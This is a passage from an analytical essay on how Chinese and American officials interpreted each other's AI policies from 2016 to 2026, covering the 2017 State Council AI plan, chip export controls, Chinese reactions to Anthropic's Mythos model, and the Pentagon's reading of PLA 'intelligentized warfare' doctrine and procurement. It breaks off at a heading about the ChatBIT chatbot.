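The United States, like Japan before it, published much of its thinking about AI, and Chinese officials, military officers and scholars read it closely. From 2016 on, they tried to work out what American machines, government reports and trade rules meant for China. The Chinese government was building its own AI and chip industries over the same years, so we again have to ask whether these readers judged American intentions correctly and whether their judgement caused the spending.

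### AlphaGo, the Obama reports and the Third Offset

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher on Chinese AI, calls the match a watershed because broadcasters showed it throughout China. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, the country's main search engine, jumped afterwards. Military officers also took an interest, and the editors of *China Military Science* wrote up a workshop on the match. In *AlphaGo and Beyond*, Kania (2017) described a Chinese military looking ahead to "intelligentized" warfare, which is built around AI. She later explained that Go resembles war in its strategy and tactics, so a machine's win at Go suggests that AI could also help make decisions in war.

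The match showed only what one company could do, so Chinese readers looked for the American government's intentions in three reports that the Obama administration published later in 2016. The reports covered the future of AI, a national research strategy and the economic effects of automation. Ding says some Chinese policymakers concluded that the United States was much further ahead in planning for AI. According to Kania, the reports attracted more attention in China than in the United States, and Chinese readers expected Washington to launch a major national strategy.

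Washington did not launch the AI programme that Chinese readers of the White House reports had expected. By May 2017, a press report reposted on Slashdot was contrasting rising Chinese spending with American cuts, and President Trump's February 2019 order on AI came with no new money. The Chinese readers' mistake was reasonable, because reports written by the White House were better evidence of policy than a scholar's article. But an election put a different administration in charge of carrying them out.

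Chinese officers were also studying the Pentagon's Third Offset, a strategy begun around 2014 to widen the American lead in military technology as Russian and Chinese forces improved. Its best-known advocate, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, worried about competitors who "go to Terminators". A Hoover Institution paper finds that China's reaction to the strategy shaped the priorities of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, under Xi Jinping. A specialist wrote in The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* that early PLA thinking about AI drew on close study of the Third Offset, and that PLA writers expected to use AI in much the same ways as Americans did, such as for unmanned weapons and to support commanders' decisions. The specialist described the PLA as still speculating and experimenting, and thought its distinctive strategic culture could yet lead its ideas away from American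 ones. Chinese officers were now using the American programme, which Work had partly justified by what China might do, as a reason to do something similar.

### The plan of July 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. In the opening assessment, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it called AI "a new focus of international competition". It wrote that "the world's major developed countries" were using AI to strengthen their competitiveness and national security, and that China had to seize the initiative. The assessment does not name AlphaGo, the Pentagon or the United States. Much of it concerns problems at home, including economic reform, an ageing population, poor public services and the risk of social unrest.

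The plan has three deadlines:

| By | Position China is to reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "in step with globally advanced levels" | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies at "a world-leading level" and AI the main driver of industrial upgrading | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
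| 2030 | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) | over 10 trillion yuan |

Each stage of the plan also has goals for regulation, from initial ethical norms in some areas by 2020 to a fuller set of laws by 2030. The State Council wanted companies to choose the technical direction and the government to plan, support and regulate. It also wanted civilian and military researchers to share results and resources. Kot argues that a plan partly influenced by American documents therefore gave American officials a new reason to be suspicious.

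The State Council's plan drew on the Obama reports, though how much is disputed. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) compares them point by point and finds that both call for more long-term research funding, cooperation between government and companies, training for specialists, and work on AI's risks. Any government planning for AI would probably list these, so they are weak evidence of copying. The article also finds many matching policy details, which are harder to explain by chance. But a government can borrow a rival's policy without fearing the rival, so the resemblance cannot show whether fear of the United States motivated the State Council.

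The testimony about AlphaGo is more direct. Two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI told the *New York Times* that AlphaGo's victories spurred politicians to invest. An article republished by CNAS (2017), an American think tank, cites them and compares the victories to Sputnik. The professors were in a good position to know, though people who advise on AI policy also benefit when it is seen as important.

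The timing limits how much of China's AI planning AlphaGo can explain. In May 2016, two months after Lee's defeat and some months before the Obama reports, Chinese ministries issued the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by Georgetown's CSET, to carry out State Council guidance from 2015. MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future* reports that in early 2017 the government added AI to its innovation strategy for the period to 2030. AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie only in late May that year, when the professors said that a multibillion-dollar initiative was already in preparation. Ke's defeat therefore came too late to have started the State Council's plan, which was finished on 8 July.

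China's large technology firms had invested heavily in AI even earlier, well before the government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich (2018) note in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. China would therefore almost certainly have had an AI policy without AlphaGo or the Obama reports. AlphaGo and the reports more plausibly explain why AI became a national priority so quickly and why parts of the policy look American.

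### The chip controls of October 2022

In 2017 the State Council listed "high-end chips" among the things China lacked. Two years later Kania still considered the country deeply dependent on imported chips, and said it had "poured a lot of money into that industry without a lot of results". On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them.

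Many people outside China thought the controls went beyond military concerns. Kot quotes the analyst Gregory Allen, who said Washington meant to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". Another analyst expected the controls to cause economic damage far out of proportion to the military worries officials cited, and believed the aim was to stop China from becoming an advanced economic peer. Chinese officials and commentators call this aim containment, a Cold War term for preventing a rival from extending its power.

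This reading affected diplomacy in 2024, when American officials went to Geneva to discuss the dangers of AI that escapes human control. Four people who attended told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Chinese delegation dismissed the subject as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. In the newspaper's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says that Beijing naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". This suspicion did not rule out every agreement, since Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

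#### Chip spending before and after the controls

China's main chip subsidy is eight years older than the controls. The government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and added a second phase of about 204 billion yuan in 2019. In February 2022, planners approved a national network of computing hubs to move data processing from the crowded east of the country to the west. The only one of these measures that followed the controls was the Big Fund's third phase, which added 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024.

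Some of the money in that third phase would probably have come anyway. The second phase was 47 percent larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, which is 44 billion, or an eighth, less than its actual size. But two earlier phases are too few to establish a trend, and the second may itself have been partly a response to American restrictions. The United States had put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, months before that phase.

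Two other events in late 2022 make it harder to isolate the effect of the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, less than two months after the controls, and Kot reports that Chinese companies then poured resources into catching up. They would have wanted more computing power even if American chips had remained freely available. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also reports that in 2022 the Chinese government began to relax a two-year crackdown on technology companies in order to revive growth.

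The controls could have caused new spending even if Beijing had misjudged the motive behind them, because a country that loses its chip supplier has reason to make its own.

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners anywhere in the world access to two of its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic temporarily switched the models off before it settled the matter with the administration. The order is poor evidence that Washington is trying to contain China, because it also covered American allies and Anthropic had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025. But Fortune (2026) said the order might vindicate China's pursuit of technological self-sufficiency, since it showed how suddenly Washington could cut off access to a product.

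### Chinese reactions to Mythos

Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too good at finding software flaws to release publicly, gave Chinese officials a more direct reason for concern. At an unofficial US-China meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access, and the company refused. According to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which draws on *New York Times* reporting, American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the National Security Council was alarmed. Both governments drew conclusions about intent from the same conversation, though a state could have wanted Mythos either to repair its own software or to attack someone else's.

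*China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, in The Business Times, reports, citing unnamed people, that by August officials in Beijing feared the United States could use models like Mythos as offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. The same people said Beijing was considering sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted against Chinese ones, but was not preparing any immediate move. Wu Xinbo, director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, linked the concern to a wider fear that American AI companies collect data and share it with their government or military.

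Chinese fears that Mythos would be used offensively had a factual basis. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, including China's. These tests show preparation but not a decision to attack. Chinese officials who assumed the worst were in the same position as American officials assessing Chinese access to a power grid.

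By May, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, had heard conflicting accounts of how Chinese officials viewed Mythos. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* he says that some of his contacts found officials confident that it was just another cyber tool, while others found them shaken and eager to talk. He did not know which view the Communist Party leadership held. Chinese developers also had commercial worries. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes a pessimistic article in Founder Park, a publication for Chinese entrepreneurs, about companies that offer open but weaker models. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

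Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, criticised American policy on two grounds in August. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* quotes a post complaining that the US government had "repeatedly retreated" from guarding the security boundaries around AI. The post also called American proposals for control an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies". These complaints are compatible if the objection is to who makes the rules. The account had proposed a tiered system in which access to a new model would depend on its power and risks, so it did not oppose restricting dangerous models.

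### The Chinese reading of the slowdown debate

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, which he wrote would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. An editorial in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

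Amodei had put the slowdown and the chip restrictions in one essay before the editorial writers connected them. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that if the United States wants China to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced models while denying it the chips to build them, Beijing will ask what the cooperation would consist of. Amodei could answer that a slowdown is safer if the more cautious side is ahead, but this would persuade a Chinese official only if the official accepted that the American side is more cautious.

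Three days after the editorial, Qi (2026) extended the argument to Amodei's opponents in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that a moratorium would cost the United States its advantage over China. The experts Qi interviewed for Global Times said that both camps wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, said that leading companies wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept running. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought that talk of runaway AI gave companies an excuse for huge investments that had not yet brought them an overwhelming lead.

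Johnson did give competition with China as his reason, so the interpretation is partly right about the officials. But it fits any American position. If wanting to slow down and refusing to slow down both count as containing China, neither is evidence of containment. Team B made a similar mistake when it treated the lack of evidence for a Soviet submarine detector as a reason to suspect one existed. Ma's prediction that no company will slow down is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong.

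Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, made a sharper criticism in the same article, saying that Americans always assume other countries will do to them "what they would do to others". This is a fair description of mirror imaging, though Zhou also attributes one way of thinking to a whole country. Foreign readers could mistake these interviews for Chinese policy. Global Times is a state newspaper, so its articles show which arguments the authorities are content to see in print, but not what the leadership says in private.

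Chinese leaders treated some American positions as less hostile than others. President Trump called efforts to restrain AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Before meeting Xi on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out that an American president had in effect sided with Beijing against his own country's advocates of restraint. The two governments then agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

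Neither measure limits what either country may build. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) notes that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification and so does not amount to arms control. Scholars have made proposals that come closer. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (The Straits Times) describes recommendations by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who wants both countries to forbid AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Neither government has endorsed them, though Jiang belongs to a group whose work helps inform official talks. Evidence that Chinese officials have privately sought arms control is much weaker. Sheehan's contacts described officials who wanted to talk about Mythos, which does not show that they would accept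 limits.

### Military use or containment?

American officials say they imposed the chip controls because China uses chips for military purposes. The Commerce Department justified the October 2022 rules by stating that the PLA had used supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. A month later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China". Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in April 2023 that Washington had not designed the controls to stifle China's economic modernisation.

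Both readings could be true, since officials may block chips because the PLA uses them and also welcome the commercial damage. The breadth of the controls fits either reading, because officials trying to hold back China's whole economy would block every Chinese buyer, and so would officials who cared only about the PLA but could not tell which buyers would pass chips to it.

American conduct since then fits neither reading well. The Trump administration has repeatedly changed its mind about letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, and Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, calls its policy "incoherent". A government that was set on containing China, or convinced that the chips were going into weapons, would be unlikely to keep reconsidering these sales. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said in 2026 that the administration wanted "to widen the gap between America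 and the rest of the world". Her remark supports the Chinese reading of current policy, but a different administration wrote the 2022 rules.

The Commerce Department's internal drafts of those rules would be better evidence, as DARPA's were for the Strategic Computing Initiative. They could show how officials chose the performance limits for chips. Limits based on the computing needed to simulate a warhead or a missile would support the American account. Limits based on what a Chinese company needed to train a competitive commercial model would support the Chinese account, unless the drafts also explained why such models were a military danger.

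Beijing could test the motive behind US chip controls without waiting for archives to open. It could let inspectors confirm that imported chips stayed in civilian data centres and did no work for the PLA. US officials worried about military use would then have a reason to permit more sales, while those who wanted to keep China behind would still refuse. But China would have to open its data centres before it knew how Washington would respond, and a government that suspects a trap in American proposals has little reason to do that.

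## Chinese military doctrine as the Pentagon reads it

American officials defended the chip controls by pointing to what the PLA does with chips. What the PLA wants from AI is harder to establish, because its highest-level plans are secret and it has not fought a war in decades. American analysts therefore rely on what Chinese officers write and, more recently, on what PLA units try to buy. Over the same years, the Pentagon has started several programmes meant to keep American forces ahead.

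### Intelligentized warfare and the texts that mention it

"Intelligentized warfare" is a literal translation of a Chinese term for war in which AI matters as much as computers and networks do now. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) says that Chinese leaders describe military modernisation as three steps. An army mechanises by acquiring advanced machinery, "informatizes" by connecting it to networks and data, and "intelligentizes" by adding AI. A mechanised coastal unit, for example, has an anti-ship missile. An informatized one also receives radar and satellite tracks from elsewhere. In an intelligentized one, software would merge those tracks, pick out the likely aircraft carrier and suggest which battery should fire.

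The term appears in texts of very different authority:

| Text | Who stands behind it | What outsiders know of it |
|---|---|---|
| Military strategic guidelines, under revision since about 2022 | Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA | Secret; analysts infer the contents from other writings |
| Xi Jinping's report to the Party Congress, 2022 | Communist Party leadership | Tells the PLA to study "informationized and intelligent warfare" |
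| Defence white paper, 2019 | Chinese government | Describes intelligent warfare as "on the horizon" |
| Statements by senior officers, such as Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi in 2017 | The officer, with the weight of his post | Liu expected AI to bring "a profound military revolution" |
| Newspaper commentaries and journal articles | Often only the author | Detailed ideas about how to fight with AI |

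The most authoritative public texts contain only a phrase or two about AI, so analysts studying how the PLA would use it have to turn to officers and academics whose views may never become policy. It can be hard to tell which of them matter. In June 2019 testimony, Kania (2019) described one commentary in the PLA's newspaper as "seemingly authoritative". Its author had argued that humans and machines would typically cooperate in intelligentized operations.

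### Elsa Kania's study of 2017

Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) introduced many American readers to the idea. Kania drew on Chinese government plans, press reports, technical publications and articles by civilian and military scholars, and spoke to PLA academics. She did not give a sample size or count how many writers held each view, so readers cannot tell which opinions were common.

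Kania found that Chinese officers feared falling behind. The PLA had failed to keep pace when computers and networks changed warfare, and its writers worried that AI would open another "generational gap" with the United States. Some also warned of a "technological surprise attack". Liu, who headed the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, concluded that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted". The PLA hoped to use AI in unmanned weapons, intelligence analysis, war games and advice to commanders. Kania raised the possibility that a swarm of drones could overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences.

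Kania wrote that the PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy, and she found no agreed theory of AI in war. She detected "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" in some writing, but also warnings from Chinese authors that AI was not all-powerful. China was also short of AI specialists. LinkedIn data showed 50,000 people in AI jobs there and 850,000 in the United States, but probably missed many Chinese workers because the site was much less popular in China.

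Kania's most worrying inference was that the PLA might be more willing than the US military to let machines act without human control. She based this partly on how little PLA writers had said about legal and ethical limits, which is weak evidence because officers may discuss such limits privately or may not have considered them yet. She also thought the PLA was likely to worry about whether it could control autonomous weapons, and the newspaper commentary she later cited favoured keeping humans involved.

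Some readers overlooked these qualifications. Shephard Media's *China's AI revolution threatens US* said Kania was writing about an AI superpower that could "effectively destroy the American military by 2030". The date probably came from the State Council's AI plan, which sets 2030 as a deadline for research and industry. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute republished the study's summary, which brought the argument to people who plan for war with China. In 2021 Kania wrote that her understanding of intelligentized warfare had evolved since early 2017.

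Other analysts have since made their samples explicit. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), published by the US defence research organisation CNA, surveys 52 articles that appeared between October 2017 and December 2020 in outlets that included Communist Party media. Because the sample is fixed, others can repeat the work. But people who write about intelligent warfare are more likely to believe in it than PLA officers in general, so even a careful survey of their articles may exaggerate the PLA's interest.

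### What PLA units have tried to buy

Procurement notices are a better test, because a unit that publishes one intends to spend money. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, of Georgetown's CSET, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies.

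The notices show that the PLA's interest in AI is practical as well as theoretical. Units asked for software to merge intelligence from several sources, recommend decisions, predict unrest abroad, and produce or detect deepfakes. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American space systems. These are sensible targets for a force planning to fight the United States near China's coast, and on this point the notices match what PLA strategists write.

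However, most of the notices had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system. This suggests that units were experimenting. The data exclude classified purchases, so the PLA could be buying larger systems in secret. A notice also does not show that a company delivered the product or that it worked. Outsiders cannot easily check the study by Probasco and colleagues, since the notices are no longer online and they withheld references to individual documents, partly because the documents are sensitive.

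According to the CSET paper, AI that helps commanders decide especially attracts the PLA because it hopes the technology will compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Other Chinese sources contain similar doubts. Military researchers complained that the PLA lacked people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing propaganda for foreigners, according to the Pentagon's 2024 report on China, quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). The PLA could use generative AI to fill the gap. Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the CSET paper, had earlier reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found defence experts who doubted that the PLA had the data, sensors and networks that military AI needs. In its 2019 white paper, the Chinese government conceded that the PLA still lagged "far behind the world's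 leading militaries".

PLA writers might exaggerate these faults to win larger budgets, just as American officers may exaggerate Chinese strengths. But the complaints come from several kinds of source and concern specific problems, so they are hard to dismiss as lobbying. They also change what analysts can infer about intentions from a purchase. A unit that buys software to advise its commanders may be preparing a new way of war, or it may not trust them to decide well without help.

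### The drones Mark Esper described

On 5 November 2019 US Defense Secretary Mark Esper told a conference in Washington that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy, including the ability to conduct lethal targeted strikes". Some headlines left out the word "advertised" and reported that China was exporting killer robots.

Esper did not name a company, but his description fitted Ziyan, a Chinese maker of small helicopter drones. Earlier that year, the analyst Gregory Allen had quoted Ziyan's website in a paper on Chinese AI. The company claimed that its Blowfish A2 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including reconnaissance and precision strikes, and offered to fit the drone with missiles or machine guns. Allen reported that Ziyan had sold the A2 to the United Arab Emirates.

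Ziyan's claim is compatible with three different meanings of "autonomous". A drone may fly a route without a pilot. It may also attack a place that an operator has already chosen. Only a more advanced weapon, the kind people usually mean by a killer robot, can search an area, decide which person or vehicle to attack, and fire without further orders.

A Chinese company advertised an armed drone, the A2, as autonomous and reportedly found a buyer. No public test has shown that the A2 could choose its own targets, and companies have a reason to make the weapons they sell sound advanced. Kania (2020) cautioned in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that the sophistication of Chinese weapons advertised as autonomous was difficult to evaluate. She found that progress so far had built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles.

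Esper's sentence was accurate as a description of how the drone was advertised. But an export brochure is poor evidence of how the PLA intends to fight, since it shows only what a company thought foreign customers would want. Esper made the claim in a speech arguing that the United States had to be first to master military AI. The Pentagon had opened its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the year before, so the drone cannot explain why the Pentagon wanted AI. Esper used it as a vivid example of what might happen if a less scrupulous rival mastered military AI first.

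### The Pentagon's report of December 2025

The Pentagon describes Chinese doctrine most fully in an annual report to Congress. The 2025 edition is *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), published by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It states that China expects AI to bring about the next revolution in military affairs, and that the PLA has yet to settle its theory and doctrine for this kind of war and spent 2024 experimenting. Kania had also found no agreed theory eight years earlier.

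The PLA calls its main concept for fighting the United States Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. Under it, the PLA would collect information from sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space, use AI to find weak points in the American force, and strike them quickly. PLA writers began to discuss the concept in 2021. The Pentagon places it between the secret strategic guidelines and the detailed rules by which units train, so it has more authority than one officer's theory. American plans are quite similar in this respect, as commanders want AI to connect their sensors to their weapons faster than an enemy can react.

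The report's summary is more definite than its chapters. The summary says China's top military strategy "focuses squarely on overcoming the United States" through "national total war". The relevant chapter says these strategic guidelines are not public and only "appear to be" focused on the United States. It also explains that the PLA uses "total war" to mean mobilising the whole country. The PLA probably still expects to keep its political aims limited. A member of Congress who read only the summary would miss these qualifications.

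The Pentagon also links two of Xi's statements that he did not link himself. It quotes his 2022 report to the Party Congress as describing external attempts to "exert maximum pressure on China", and says this pressure required the PLA to study intelligent warfare. Xi mentioned the pressure while reviewing the party's record, and the study of intelligent warfare much later, in the chapter on the armed forces. The quotations alone do not prove that the pressure led to the study, but the Pentagon may be right, since PLA researchers do write anxiously about American strategy.

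According to the Pentagon, Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap with leading American language models in 2024. Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", which moves technology between civilian and military users, gives the PLA a chance to adopt this work, and Chinese military researchers have experimented with both American and Chinese open models. The PLA still has some way to go before this work becomes a weapon in service, and the Pentagon also found that China was behind the West in the most advanced AI chips.

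### "The global AI leader by 2030"

In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) makes the broader claim that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". The unclassified text cites no evidence for this, though classified versions may.

The year matches the State Council's AI plan of 2017, which is the most likely public source. Three differences are worth noting:

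- The State Council wanted China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center". The Chinese word for "primary" can also mean "major", and Chinese has no equivalent of "the", so the phrase could be translated as "a major AI innovation centre in the world". The State Council also wanted Chinese AI as a whole to reach a world-leading level by then, which supports the more ambitious translation.
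- The plan does not mention displacing the United States. But if only one country can lead, China would have to overtake the current leader.
- The 2030 targets in the plan concern research, industry and regulation. It includes military uses, but no date by which the PLA should be ahead of American forces.

A fair summary of the document would therefore be that China aims to be among the world leaders in AI by 2030, and probably to be first. The word "displace" makes the same ambition sound directed at the United States. This wording matters when officials use the goal as evidence of hostile intent, because even a China interested only in economic growth might want to lead in AI.

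The agencies' wording also became more definite between 2025 and 2026. Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* quotes their 2025 assessment that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. Intelligence agencies use such words to indicate how confident they are. The 2026 assessment dropped the qualification and stated the aim as fact. The agencies may only have wanted a shorter sentence, since they published no new evidence that would explain greater confidence.

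Journalists sometimes make intelligence judgements sound even more certain. A writer for The Cipher Brief attributed the 2025 wording about a national strategy to the 2026 assessment. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told senators about a "China-run" extortion operation that used AI. In her prepared statement, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), Gabbard attributed the operation only to "cyber actors" and did not link it to China, though she may have departed from that text when she spoke.

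In a sentence of the assessment that has received less attention, the agencies write that American leadership in AI "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own". This nearly describes the security dilemma. If the agencies are right, some of China's effort is a response to the American lead, and a larger American effort would probably prompt China to do more.

### From Replicator to the AI Acceleration Strategy

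Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator programme in August 2023, under which the Pentagon would field several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, all cheap enough to lose in battle. She said the aim was to overcome "the PRC's biggest advantage, which is mass", meaning China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people.

Hicks was therefore responding to forces that American intelligence could count. China's shipbuilding would have given her the same reason to want cheap drones even if PLA theorists had never written about intelligentized warfare. Ukraine had also shown since 2022 what such drones could do against a larger army. The most important judgement about intentions was that Beijing might attack Taiwan. The Pentagon says the PLA has to be ready for such a war by 2027, and Hicks's schedule would have put the drones in service before then.

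The Pentagon missed her target of thousands of systems. By August 2025 it had reportedly fielded hundreds, and it handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It had already begun a second phase of Replicator to protect bases from small drones, which many governments and armed groups can buy.

The Pentagon has since requested far more money for drones while being less specific about which rival it has in mind and what that rival would do. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to buy and use small drones much faster, because "our adversaries collectively produce millions of cheap drones each year". He presumably meant mainly China, which makes far more drones than any other country. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance Program, roughly a hundred times the $500 million or so a year it had sought for Replicator,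 though not all of the newer request is for attack drones.

The AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 goes further in this direction. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three coordinated memoranda of 9 January and a speech by Hegseth three days later. In the main memorandum, published by the Department of War (2026), Hegseth writes of "our adversaries", "AI-enabled adversaries" and an "AI arms race" but never names China, so readers have to infer that he means it. A classified annex may be more specific.

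Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with one responsible leader and a first demonstration within six months:

- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite military units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for decisions ranging from campaign planning to the choice and attack of targets.
- **Ender's Foundry** builds faster simulations, so that American forces "stay ahead of AI-enabled adversaries".
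- **Open Arsenal** is meant to turn technical intelligence about foreign weapons into new American ones "in hours not years".
- **Project Grant** concerns deterrence, which it is meant to change from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure".
- **GenAI.mil** gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.
- **Enterprise Agents** automates office work.

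He also wanted the military to be using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A board would meet monthly to remove "blockers", among which he listed testing and certification, and could waive any requirement not set by law.

The memorandum contains little about the PLA's plans. According to Hegseth, commercial AI "coming out of America's private sector" sets the pace of the race, and the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI. On this account, the Pentagon must keep up with American companies. At least five of the seven projects would make as much sense if the main adversary were Russia, and Enterprise Agents would make sense without any adversary. Similarly, the technical core of DARPA's 1983 plan stayed the same when officials replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the foreign threat.

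The latest assessments also appear to have come too late to cause the purchases. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in early December 2025, a few weeks before it released its China report. Hegseth signed the AI strategy two months before the March threat assessment. Earlier editions contained similar warnings, so the general belief that China was catching up could have influenced him. But no public document connects a particular finding about Chinese doctrine to any of the seven projects.

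### Planning for the worst reading

One argument for assuming the worst is that outsiders cannot see the strategic guidelines or the PLA's classified purchases. Carlos Perez of TrustedSec, a security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief, says China also has AI models it has not released, so the gap between China and the United States may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Another argument is that armed forces need years to adopt a new technology. If the Pentagon waits until the PLA has fielded a working AI system, it may be unable to respond before a war.

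*What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026), published in The National Interest, argues that the intelligence agencies understate both cyber threats and China's strategy towards Taiwan. The agencies judged that Beijing would probably seek unification without a war, although it is building the ability to take the island by force. Planners have to take that ability seriously even if the judgement is right, because Chinese leaders could change their minds.

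Those who think this misjudges the PLA can cite the Pentagon's own findings that the PLA's doctrine for intelligentized warfare is unfinished, that its officers have no recent combat experience, and that corruption inquiries have removed senior commanders, including a former defence minister who had run weapons procurement. The procurement notices mostly describe small experiments. The Cipher Brief, by contrast, describes China as already "integrating swarm intelligence into military doctrine". A government that mistakes an experiment for a deployed weapon will think it has less time than it does, and may decide there isn't time to test its own weapons.

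The Pentagon reports that Chinese military researchers, in turn, cite US strategy documents, including those that call China the "pacing threat", when they argue about what the PLA's guidelines should contain. They can now cite a memorandum in which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promises to approach risks "as if we were at war". Hegseth may have meant only to hurry his own bureaucracy, but a Chinese officer who applied the methods American analysts use on the PLA would probably treat the memorandum as authoritative, since he signed it and ordered the armed forces to act on it.

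Each purchase is best judged separately. Cheap drones and defences against them are useful against a large Chinese force whether or not the PLA masters AI, so the case for buying them doesn't depend on the doctrine analysts being right. Waiving tests makes sense only if the PLA is so close to fielding effective AI that a few months' delay would be more dangerous than an unreliable American system. The Pentagon's evidence of December 2025 does not support that judgement, and Hegseth offered no other evidence in public.

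Procurement notices could show the PLA moving from experimenting with AI to deploying it, if units began to order the same system in large quantities, with longer contracts and money for training and maintenance. CSET has not reported this pattern for 2023 and 2024, though its study leaves out classified orders and most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles.

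## A chatbot built on Llama by Chinese military researchers

Most of the PLA's publicly known AI projects are small and get little attention outside China. ChatBIT got more because its developers had built it on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Reuters reported this on 1 November 2024, and three days later Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

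### What the developers built

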